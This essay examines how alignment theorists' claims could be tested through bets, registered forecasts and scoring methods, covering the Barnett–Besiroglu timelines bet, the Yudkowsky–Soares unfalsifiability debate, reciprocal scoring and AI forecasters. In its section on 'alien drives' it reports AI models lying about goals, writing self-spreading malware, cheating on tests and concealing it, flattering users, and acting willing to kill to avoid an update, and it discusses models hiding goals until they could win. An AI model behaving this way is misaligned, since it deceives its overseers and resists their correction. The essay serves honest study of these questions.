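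Readers complained that the offer didn't contradict the post. Accepting the 2030 bet made sense only if you thought it at least 75% likely that two or more milestones would be met, and someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance needn't be that confident. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that such a person should be, because the milestones were much easier to reach than dangerous AI. Another reader noted that a taker certain of winning would earn a third on their money over nearly eight years, which is less than 4% a year and worse than many people expect from an index fund. The low number of takers therefore doesn't show that people with short timelines were insincere, although Barnett later said he was surprised that more of them hadn't accepted.

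Barnett soon regretted the terms. A few months later, Google announced a large improvement on MATH. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of the problems, and when he downloaded them he found many of them routine. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. In a retrospective, he found an error in nearly every item on the list, though he still stood by the one about the dishwasher. For example, a simple extrapolation of past trends would have predicted the training run. Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

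Barnett conceded the bet before he had strictly lost it. The MMLU milestone required a score above 80% in all 57 subjects, and GPT-4's 86.4% was an average, which doesn't show that it passed 80% in every subject. One winner accepted the money but offered to return it if Barnett turned out to have won. The money didn't have to be returned, because by Christiano's ruling the Olympiad milestone was met in July 2025, months before the deadline.

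People then disagreed about what the loss meant. One reader argued that the bet had tested the short-timelines hypothesis, so Barnett should now accept that hypothesis and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He still thought there was a large gap between doing well on tests and remaking the economy. In Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he admitted that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones.

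Both explanations are plausible, but nobody can tell how much each contributed, because the offer didn't specify what losing would imply. Barnett had insisted that it was only a bet and needed no argument, since people would make fewer bets if each required an essay. He was right about that, but one sentence stating what his median date would be if he won and if he lost would have taken little effort and answered most of the later questions.

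### Bets on alignment itself

All of these bets are about how capable AI will become or whether the world will survive it. Other public wagers are similar. Caplan has bet Barnett that AI won't pass his economics exams in 2029, and Besiroglu has a bet with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop about deep learning and program synthesis, a rival way of building AI. It is easier to write rules for settling a bet on whether an AI can pass an exam than for one on whether it is honest.

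Public bets on alignment are hard to find, even for 2025 and 2026. The closest examples are a wager Roger discussed with a critic about the legibility of models' reasoning and one Turner discussed with a critic about the mouse in the maze. Neither pair agreed on a test that would have settled their main dispute.

The experiment with the programming task would make a better bet than the Olympiad. Suppose one theorist gives a 60% chance that a named model will take another user's computing power in at least 5 of 100 runs, and a rival gives it 20%. If they settle by the difference in Brier scores on a $100 scale, the rival pays $48 if the model does this and the theorist pays $32 if it doesn't. Each expects to gain $16, which is 25 times as much as Christiano and Yudkowsky would have expected on the same scale. In epistemic credit, the theorist would win log₂(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.6 bits if right and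 the rival log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit, so both could lose a substantial amount.

Besides following the usual rules for a registered forecast, each theorist should write down what their credence in the larger claim would be after each possible result. If the result would hardly change either theorist's credence, they have found a disagreement about the experiment and should keep looking for one about alignment.

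## When the deciding evidence would arrive too late

Some theorists decline to make any forecasts or bets about near-term AI. They argue that nothing people can observe before very powerful AI arrives would settle their main claim, so a near-term forecast would test something else.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make several arguments of this sort in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. They argue that AI systems trained with anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues replied that if the theory has testable consequences only for future superintelligence, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They want a theory of how training works that also has consequences for weaker systems,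 and they agree that asking to see an unfriendly superintelligence would be unreasonable. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of declaring their views compatible with every new result.

Theorists give at least four reasons for refusing to commit themselves, and a good reason for refusing to make one forecast may not be a good reason for refusing to make another.

### Only one try

Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal." A developer can test an alignment method on weaker systems, but these can't kill everyone or stop people from changing the systems' goals. The method must already work by the time a system can do these things. Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between these two situations the greatest difficulty in aligning superintelligence. Until the method failed, optimists and pessimists would see the same record of human survival.

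Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily and too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in this middle range too, where people can notice problems and correct them. They add that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared AI to captive dragons, which will roast you once fully grown, however quickly they grew. Barnett and colleagues answer that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether slow growth would help.

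Slow growth gives developers more chances to learn, but there will still be a first system that could succeed if it tried. How much developers learn before then depends on whether weaker systems try and fail. Developers will see many clumsy attempts if AIs act on bad goals as soon as they have them, but if AIs wait until they are likely to win, weak and strong systems will look equally well behaved. The one-try argument therefore depends on the claim that some systems in the middle range will hide their goals. Researchers can investigate this, for example by checking whether models behave worse when they have reason to think nobody is watching. A theorist who makes the one-try argument can reasonably decline to forecast the final test, but should still forecast the results of experiments like these.

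### Endpoints and paths

People can sometimes predict where a process will end without knowing how it will get there. You can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but you can be sure it will beat you. Similarly, an atom with a half-life of one minute has a 50% chance of decaying in the next minute, so nobody can say exactly when it will decay. But its chance of lasting an hour is (1/2)^60, or about one in a billion billion.

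Barnett has called this reply a cop-out, because forecasts usually get harder as they reach further ahead. He accepts that chemists can predict the final state of a reaction more easily than the steps in between, but says they have strong theory and many experiments to rely on. He sees no comparable reason to expect AI development to end in extinction. He also thinks the chess example assumes too much. In chess, both players want to win and agree on what winning is. An AI might not want to win anything, and if it did, it might end up with more resources than humans have without killing them.

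Someone who understands why a process ends as it does can usually predict something about what will happen along the way. A physicist can't predict when a single atom will decay, but can predict that out of a million atoms with a half-life of one minute, about half will be left after one minute and a quarter after two. A chess player who can't guess Stockfish's moves can still predict roughly how often it will beat weaker programs. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to look for it next month.

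One defender of the endpoint argument offered a better example. Centuries before anyone built an aeroplane, Leonardo da Vinci reasoned that people should be able to fly because birds can. He was right, even though he didn't know what a working machine would look like. But such reasoning shows only that something is possible, and Barnett already accepts that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. As with Omohundro's drives, getting from "could" to "very probably will" requires further assumptions, and those may well have implications for the path to superintelligence.

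In Yudkowsky's dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated promises investors their money back with a profit in two years. A character called the Epistemologist warns that the company is a fraud, but can't say that it will fail within two years, because enough new investors might join to keep it going. The spokesperson calls the warning unfalsifiable. The warning is still sound. A Ponzi scheme pays old investors with new investors' money, so you would expect it to have a record of prompt payment before it collapses.

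The Epistemologist could still commit to more than this, because an auditor could check the accounts to find out where the money comes from. For AI, the closest equivalent to the accounts is a model's internal activity, which researchers can read only in part. The Epistemologist could also estimate how likely such a scheme is to collapse each year. If that chance is 30%, and almost zero for an honest fund, the scheme has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of lasting five years. Five good years should then cut the odds of fraud to about a sixth of what they were. A theorist who can't say when AI will become dangerous can likewise estimate the chance of serious trouble at each level of ability, and lower their credence as systems pass those levels safely.

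### Models trained to seem friendly

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason for doubting present evidence in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's supplement. Developers train a language model until it says that it is friendly, so its saying so is poor evidence about what goes on inside it, just as a model that plays a sea captain doesn't become one. They add in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI which acts nice 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. Many different goals could produce the same nice behavior, and they think most of those goals would lead to disaster if a far more capable system pursued them.

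Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could say this about a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many possible goals could explain the cookies, including a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody has spent months training the colleague to look generous. But it does show a weakness in counting the possible goals, which settles little unless you also know which of them training tends to produce.

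A theorist can discount good behaviour only up to a point. Suppose a badly aligned model would behave well in 99.9% of conversations and a well aligned one in 99.99%. The likelihood ratio from one good conversation is 0.999/0.9999, which is almost exactly 1. But if the conversations are independent, 10,000 good ones in a row favour the well aligned model by about 8,000 to 1. That much good behaviour can remain weak evidence only if both kinds of model behave well equally often in ordinary use. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this and say the difference will show in unusual cases, so their theory depends heavily on what happens in those cases.

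*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes a more sweeping argument, that today's models are the wrong kind of system. It argues that the systems to worry about can quietly plan how to get what they want in the real world, and that the only known examples are humans and some human groups. On this view, if language models turn out to be harmless, that would only show that they aren't such systems. The essay's author later conceded that the title might have been too strong, and that current training does provide some data on how rewards shape a system.

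If humans are the only examples, the theory should at least have consequences for humans. One reader proposed scanning people's brains during very different tasks, reasoning that a single general way of thinking should produce similar activity across the tasks. The author thought something like this might work but wasn't sure how to make it precise.

### Six behaviours, three theories

Yudkowsky and Soares offer six examples of what they call alien drives, meaning strange motives that usually but not always lead to helpful behaviour:

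- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, left itself secret notes and tried to write malware that would spread by itself. Anthropic said the released version's behaviour was roughly in line with that of other deployed models.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person, or at least acted out being willing, to avoid an update.
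- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks. One user reported that it apologized when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
- Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases contributing to psychosis or suicide.

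In their view, these cases are "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts" and contradict the idea that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person and people also flatter, cheat and blackmail. They add that such behaviour is rare, and conclude that the list fits a "human drives" theory better.

Each side cites the comparison that favors it. Suppose that the alien theory and the human theory both gave failures like these an 80% chance of appearing by 2025, and the theory that AIs are easy to make nice gave them 20%. The likelihood ratio is then 4 for either of the first two theories over the third, and 1 between the first two. The list counts against complacency, but it hardly supports alien drives over human ones. Nobody wrote down such probabilities beforehand, so readers have to guess them.

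Cheating isn't a distinctive prediction of either theory. A reader pointed out in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay that researchers had noticed such behaviour before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, an AI learning to ride a simulated bicycle got rewards for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

Some other oddities in the supplement are harder to call human. Conversations between models drift into strange gibberish. GPT-5 writes terrible prose that other models find delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, kept walling other players into a small box to protect them. Barnett and colleagues reply to the supplement's jailbreak examples that there is no reason to expect future AIs to live in a world where inputs are chosen to trip them up. But nobody was trying to trip up the model in Minecraft. The two theories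 might lead to different forecasts about behaviour like this, such as how often new models left alone together will talk in ways no human would.

It also isn't clear how much depends on the word "alien". One forum reader thought a superintelligent human would be dangerous too, only because their preferences would differ from other people's. Another objected that this is a different argument from the book's. Barnett and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans smarter, and infer that AIs with human-like morals should be acceptable too. That depends on which humans the AIs resemble, since few people would want to enhance someone who would kill to avoid being changed. Carlsmith discusses the same worry in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He suspects that AIs may be less alien than the book suggests because they first learn from human writing.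 He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but shares some of their alarm.

One reader of the essay guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't have changed their minds if none of the six behaviours had occurred. If that is true, then under the coherence condition they can't count the behaviours as evidence for their view.

### Results a theorist already expects

Even when an experiment is relevant to a theory, the theorist may refuse to take an interest because the outcome seems obvious. In a 2021 online discussion, a defender of MIRI's approach imagined a researcher telling Yudkowsky that an experiment had confirmed his prediction and should make him more confident, and Yudkowsky replying that he had already been more than confident enough.

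This reasoning is sound for Yudkowsky himself. If you are 99% sure of a result, seeing it can raise your credence in any claim by a factor of at most 1/0.99, or about 1%. But a reader who thought the same result 50% likely could double their credence in a theory that predicted it, provided the theorist wrote the prediction down first. Writing it down should be easy for someone who finds the result obvious.

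Calling a result irrelevant is a different matter. A researcher in that discussion asked, as an example, whether larger models cope better or worse with situations unlike their training. Many people in machine learning would have bet on each answer, and the researcher had guessed wrong. Yudkowsky replied that neither answer would have told him anything about alignment. He may be right, since each answer could be just as likely if alignment is hard as if it is not. He was more interested in a project by Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, that trained a model to avoid violence, because it might show what the model had learned in place of "nonviolence". That partly commits him, but a full commitment would have required him to say what he expected the model to have learned.

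A theorist whose confidence has grown over the years can't use this excuse as easily. Unless the growth came from thought alone, they must have seen something that was more likely if they were right, and seeing the opposite should have lowered their confidence. When critics put this to people sympathetic to MIRI, one answered that they had mostly updated on other people, who kept giving bad reasons for optimism. That claim is empirical and leads to forecasts, and the same person suggested one, that researchers would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. A critic who is hopeful about alignment could bet against it, if the two could agree on what counts as clear.

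### Does it count against the truth of a claim?

Kovarik, who had named jailbreaks as his crux in 2023, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for theories that we now know are true but that nobody could have tested if circumstances had been slightly different. He wanted to show that people can't dismiss a claim about AI catastrophe just because they can't test it yet.

Kovarik's best example was a group of people who have lived in a bunker all their lives. They know that things fall down, but Newton's idea that all objects attract one another would seem strange to them, and they would see no sign of it in the objects around them. A reader pointed out that they could test it by repeating the Cavendish experiment, which measures the tiny pull between heavy weights in a laboratory. They would lack only the idea for the experiment, and Kovarik agreed that this weakened his example. Theorists who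 call a claim untestable may likewise not have thought of the right experiment.

A harder case comes from cosmology. In about 100 billion years, distant galaxies will have faded from view. Astronomers living then will see one large galaxy with nothing around it and will have no way to find out that billions of others exist, even though the theory that they exist will be as true as it is now.

A claim isn't false just because nobody can test it. If no observation bears on a claim, none bears on its denial either, and untestability can't be evidence against both. Kovarik then narrowed his question to when it is a mistake to treat untestability as evidence against something. He thought doing so was a sensible rule of thumb for conspiracy theories, whose supporters have a motive to avoid tests. But in such cases the lack of a test is evidence about the people making the claim, and it weakens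 if they have another good reason for not offering one.

An untestable claim does deserve less confidence. In 2024 Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, assuming no global pause in AI development, and he understood that several people at MIRI put it above 80%. To move from 20% to 80%, a reader needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16. In the psychology example, a statistically significant result from one test planned in advance had that ratio. If experiments can't supply the evidence, arguments have to. A mathematician can become certain of a theorem by thought alone, but other mathematicians can check every step. An informal argument rarely deserves a ratio of 16, because clever people often construct persuasive arguments for false conclusions.

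In an earlier exchange over *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a defender of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* thought the critic had misunderstood falsifiability, but granted that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true. The defender could remember only one, about the surge of progress and interest in AI.

### Testable against which rival?

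One forecaster whose views resemble MIRI's, though less extreme, rejects the charge of untestability. The forecaster argues that critics can say only that a theory makes the same predictions as some rival, in which case the rival is equally untestable. If a dog is sitting in a burning room, someone who says the fire will grow and kill the dog makes a risky prediction compared with someone who says the fire will go out. But someone who says the fire will grow and somehow spare the dog makes the same predictions as the first person until the end, so neither view can be tested against the other before then.

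The history of the debate fits this picture fairly well. *IABIED Book Review* distinguishes critics who doubt that superintelligence is possible or near from optimists who expect it soon but think alignment is easy enough. Rapid progress in AI is some evidence against the doubters, but it does little to decide between Yudkowsky and the optimists, since both expected it.

Another reader answered that a claim and its denial aren't always equally testable. If Jesus returned tomorrow, the claim that he won't return would be false, but no number of days without a return could strictly refute the claim that he will. The forecaster replied that each uneventful day is still slight evidence against a return. That is true only if the believer gives some chance to a return by a particular date, which a believer who always expects it later does not.

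Both answers are right about different things. Whether an observation can favour one theory over another depends on both theories, so Barnett and colleagues can't use the lack of a deciding test as a reason to prefer their own. But a theorist who gives no date or level of AI ability runs less risk of being proved wrong than one who does. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to mark the optimists wrong or collect on the pessimists' bets. If it doesn't, the pessimists can be shown to be wrong, but only if they gave a date for their prediction.

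If the charge can apply to both sides, Barnett and colleagues should also say what would count against their view. They do offer a theory of training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to have children, yet humans invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison because evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts every connection in the network directly, as learning does in a brain. They conclude that "you do get what you train for", much as a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will come to condemn it too.

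A forum reader objected that developers don't control each connection in detail. They write a fairly simple formula for scoring the network's behaviour, let an automatic rule adjust the connections, and see what works. The genome could easily hold such instructions.

Experiments on existing models can inform this dispute, and some results challenge Barnett and colleagues' view. The experts whom Betley, Evans and colleagues surveyed didn't expect training on insecure code to make a model hostile to humans, and even the best system that Chen and colleagues built often failed to forecast the side effects of training. Training data does shape behaviour, but much less predictably than the example of the child implies. Barnett and colleagues could reply that hostility is a human trait, and that developers can find and fix such surprises. Their prediction would then be that the fixes will keep working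 as models improve, and they should say what failure rate would prove them wrong.

### Telling a principled refusal from an evasion

A theorist's refusal of a proposed test is principled if they can name a rival view under which the same result is equally likely, and then offer a different commitment on which the two views disagree. Explaining why each test is unfair without ever proposing another is evasive.

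| Reason for refusing | What the theorist can still commit to | Sign of an evasion |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive test comes only once | How often weaker systems will misbehave in secret, and how capable a system must be for the argument to cover it | The required level of ability rises whenever a more capable model behaves well |
| The endpoint is predictable but the path isn't | A chance of serious trouble at each level of ability | No amount of safe progress would lower the theorist's confidence |
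| Developers train models to seem friendly | Which unusual situations will reveal the difference, and how often | Bad behaviour in those situations counts as evidence but good behaviour doesn't |
| The result is already obvious | The forecast itself, with a date and a probability | The theorist reports having been certain only after seeing the result |

Theorists can also publish their credence in each premise. Someone who is 95% sure of a conclusion that needs several premises must be at least 95% sure of each one, so a reader can look for the premise that is easiest to test. If a theorist has several independent arguments for the same conclusion, they should say which premises each argument needs. Otherwise, when a premise fails, they can say they were relying on a different argument.

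The most demanding commitment is to name a result that the theory rules out or makes very unlikely. Yudkowsky has said there is a decent chance that companies will get AI-induced psychosis under control, with patches that push the weirdness further from view. He can reasonably reject that as a test, because optimists also expect the patches to work. But if the weirdness is still there, it should show up elsewhere, and he could say in which kinds of test and in how many of the next ten leading models. He and Soares also write that no effort by AI companies has prevented jailbreaks. They could say whether their confidence would fall, and by how much, if a model went a year without anyone managing to jailbreak it. Kovarik partly did this when he made that his crux.

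## Scoring forecasts whose outcome may never be seen

The Brier and logarithmic scores both require a known outcome. A theorist who forecasts how ten models will behave next year can therefore expect a score, but one who gives a 40% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 may never receive one. Forecasting researchers have proposed working without that outcome, either by comparing people's forecasts with other forecasts or by replacing the distant question with nearer ones.

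### Predicting another team's median

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters to predict each other. An organizer recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone answers the question, and each person's prize shrinks in proportion to

(f − m)²

where f is that person's forecast and m is the other team's median. Suppose the question is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the other team's median is 10%. Someone who said 15% has a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025. Someone who said 40% has a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, which is 36 times as large.

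Forecasters are supposed to assume that the other team is careful, so the best way to guess its median is to work out the right answer. But they could all settle on a lazy answer instead. Karger and colleagues imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. Any shared answer is stable, even zero, because nobody gains by changing theirs alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and that anyone who does the work will reach the same number, only 500 million is stable. The second condition is hard to meet in alignment, where people who do the work still disagree.

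Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything the other team doesn't know. To counter this, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with obscure articles, but not with an original argument that only its author finds convincing.

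Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that do resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned the forecasters to three groups, each with a different way to win $100.

| How to win | Error of the best-guess forecasts | Error of the full range of forecasts |
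|---|---|---|
| Be close to the true answers | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Be close to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| By lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

(These are group medians, and lower is better. Zero is the average error of the lottery group.)

On the main measure, people did about equally well whether they were predicting the true answers or the panel's forecasts (p = 0.40). On the second measure, those predicting the panel did slightly worse (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the lottery group, so predicting a panel can motivate people nearly as well as predicting the truth. But the superforecasters on the panel could win prizes for being close to the true answers. The experiment didn't test the arrangement used when a question never resolves, in which each team predicts the other and neither can be rewarded for accuracy.

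The second study did use two teams predicting each other's forecasts. In August 2020, 22 experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans COVID would kill that year, and how many it would kill if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or policy packages. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research was consistent with their forecast that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do little, but only weakly supported their top-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

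Nobody will ever know how many people the untried policies would have saved, but the forecast of total deaths resolved. The median forecast was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. If the other team's median was also close to 280,000, someone who had forecast 379,000 would have been right but penalized for missing that median by about 99,000. The two teams' agreement therefore shows that similar forecasters given similar information reach similar answers, and they can do so while making the same mistake. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

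*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends measures like this as a supplement to ordinary scores. It also proposes asking forecasters to predict which questions their peers will find revealing and which explanations they will find insightful. The 2022 tournament on existential risk used reciprocal scoring.

### A later forecaster in place of the outcome

In reciprocal scoring, the two teams answer separately. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters answer one after another, with each person seeing all the earlier answers. After every answer, the market closes with some small probability. The last forecaster, who has seen the most, then supplies a substitute for the outcome. Everyone except the last few people receives a payment for improving on the forecast before theirs:

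payment = r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the previous forecast, q is the forecaster's own and r is the last one. If the market stands at 20%, you move it to 40%, and the last forecaster says 50%, then on a $100 scale you win 100 × (0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 0.75), or about $20. If the last forecaster says 10%, you lose about $19. People who repeat the previous number earn nothing, so they can't profit from a lazy consensus the way Anna, Bob and Charlie could.

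You earn the most on average by reporting what you expect the last forecast to be. If everyone after you is honest and takes your report into account, that is your own credence, for the same reason that you can't expect your credence to rise. You might still do better by exaggerating if you could mislead the last forecaster. To prevent this, the last k people receive a flat fee, with k large enough for their evidence to outweigh a lie told by anyone before them. If each person's evidence is a plain yes or no that is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula gives k = 6. It gives a larger k when people's evidence comes in many slightly different strengths, because a small exaggeration is then more tempting.

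Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof requires four main conditions:

- Before they receive their own evidence, all the forecasters hold the same probabilities, and they all know this.
- They update correctly on evidence and care only about their average winnings.
- Their pieces of evidence are independent of each other, given the true answer.
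- The last forecaster has at least k pieces of evidence that the person being paid lacks, and each piece is at least slightly informative.

The first condition rules out most disputes about alignment. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same probabilities, and who know each other's current probabilities, can't go on disagreeing. Yudkowsky and Christiano have told each other their probabilities and still disagree, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must fail for them. The third condition is doubtful too, because alignment theorists have mostly read the same arguments. If ten of them each raise the market's probability a little because of the same essay, the last forecaster may count that essay ten times.

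The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a simpler version, in which an ordinary prediction market pays out according to its own final price, and calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value. Researchers once used this method to settle a market on whether studies would replicate, because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but its traders had expected the real results to decide their winnings, so this doesn't show how accurate a market would be if traders knew it would pay out on its own price. In theory, Srinivasan and colleagues' design guards better against such bubbles, but they ran no market and call for empirical tests.

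### Conditional trees

Another approach is to still score forecasts against real outcomes, but on nearer questions whose answers are informative about the distant one. A conditional tree arranges such questions in a chain and shows how much each answer would change the forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with invented numbers about infection. If the forecast that someone is infected starts at 10%, learning that they are vaccinated halves it to 5%, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%.

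McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used the method to study whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking for events that were at least 10% likely and would change the person's forecast a lot. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters who were sceptical of the risk spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each one in a shorter list. The team ranked the questions by value of information and compared them with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

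Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The most informative question of all was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. It offered 6.34% of the maximum possible information about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would by then be blocking many people from things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. On average, the superforecasters said this would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 13.4, which would take their average from 0.25% to about 3.4%. A separate group of concerned experts said it would multiply theirs by 1.9, from about 17% to 32%.

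The ninefold advantage exaggerates how good the method is, because neither websites nor their users choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The rankings also depend on very few people. One enthusiastic respondent did much to put the bank-account question first, and every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it. As a check, the researchers included a question drawn at random from the bottom half of the early rankings, about AI making purchases by itself. The experts rated it the second most informative question for 2030.

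In 2030 the institute can give ordinary scores to forecasts of the first events in the tree and check whether people changed their minds as they predicted. It can't score the links between those events and extinction. If everyone on the panel is wrong to think that some event multiplies the risk by 13, they can forecast the event perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. An organizer could use reciprocal scoring for the links, but if the others were mistaken, people would score best by making the same mistake.

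### Being right alone

All three methods rely on other people's judgement where the facts are missing, so none of them can penalise an error that everyone shares. The first two also cost a correct dissenter money. Suppose a theorist believes that a catastrophe is 60% likely, and everyone else says 5%. Under reciprocal scoring, the theorist incurs a penalty of 0.55², or about 0.30, for honestly saying 60% and none for saying 5%. In a self-resolving market that stands at 5%, a theorist who moves it to 60% loses about $70 on the $100 scale if the last forecaster moves it back.

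In the market Hanson imagined for Wegener, someone who kept Wegener's coupons until most geologists accepted continental drift, in the 1960s, would have been paid. A panel of geologists scoring the same person in 1915 would have penalized them for disagreeing, and nobody would have corrected the score later. This matters a great deal in conceptual research, where a new idea usually begins with one person who most colleagues think is wrong.

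Organizers can at least keep the payments from hiding what such people believe by asking forecasters for both their own belief and their prediction of what others will say. McCaslin and colleagues asked their superforecasters for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the concerned experts would say. If only the prediction can earn a prize, the theorist can report a belief of 60% and a prediction of 5% without losing anything. Karger and colleagues also describe a study of opinions about China that tested how well people could predict the forecasts of four rival schools of thought. A similar test would show whether theorists understood their opponents without requiring them to pretend to agree.

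### AI systems as forecasters and judges

A panel of AI systems would be cheap, and its members would have no friends or careers in the field to protect. AI systems are also now very good at forecasting events a few months ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting website, with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and the latest lead could easily be luck (p = 0.935). People still took the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so the choice of bots matters.

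In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from a different test. A critic replied in *The copier line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters in that test had done worse than the market price they were shown, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. Someone who copied the price would therefore have done well, but claims about superintelligence have no informative market price to copy.

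These tests also use questions that resolve soon. In its spring comparison, Metaculus scored forecasts on 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. A bot with a good record on such questions is a sensible choice for forecasting a planned experiment, but like the superforecasters, it hasn't shown that it can judge questions about 2100.

AI systems may also share one another's mistakes. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave language models a research goal and some current results, and asked them to choose what to study next. The models' choices diverged from the human authors' choices, and different models shared some preferences. Two teams of bots predicting each other's median could therefore agree because they had learned similar habits. The bots also might not be neutral about AI risk, since developers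 train models in how to talk about themselves.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested AI systems as judges of safety research. A model wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them. From these ratings, Baig and colleagues made 92 pairs in which a researcher clearly and confidently preferred one proposal, then asked other models to pick the preferred one. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the others' scores were statistically indistinguishable from chance. They estimate that human experts would score 77%.

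Some of the models' errors were crude. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

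The human figure is less impressive than it looks, because before discussion, and across all confidence levels, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about as often as by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly confident judgements after a discussion, and rose further when they required a large gap in the ratings. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

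Anthropic explains in its blog post on the test that the team had to use human judgement as the right answer, so it looked for cases where humans agree. A model that correctly preferred an unpopular proposal would therefore lose marks, as Wegener would have for continental drift. These proposals were for experiments, and researchers can eventually see which experiments taught them something, but they would probably agree even less about purely conceptual work.

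Researchers could test AI judges of conceptual work without relying on agreement. They would plant a known error in an argument, such as a premise that contradicts an earlier one, and measure how often a judge finds it. They would also need to include sound arguments, to see how often the judge reports an error that isn't there. Such a test would cover only the kinds of mistakes that people know how to make on purpose.

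## Judging a theorist by the record of past forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast about AI in 2100 yet, but many people who make such forecasts have also made short-run forecasts that have since resolved. If those with the best short-run records tended to hold one view about the long run, readers would have a reason to favour that view. The Forecasting Research Institute set out to test this with its 2022 tournament on existential risk.

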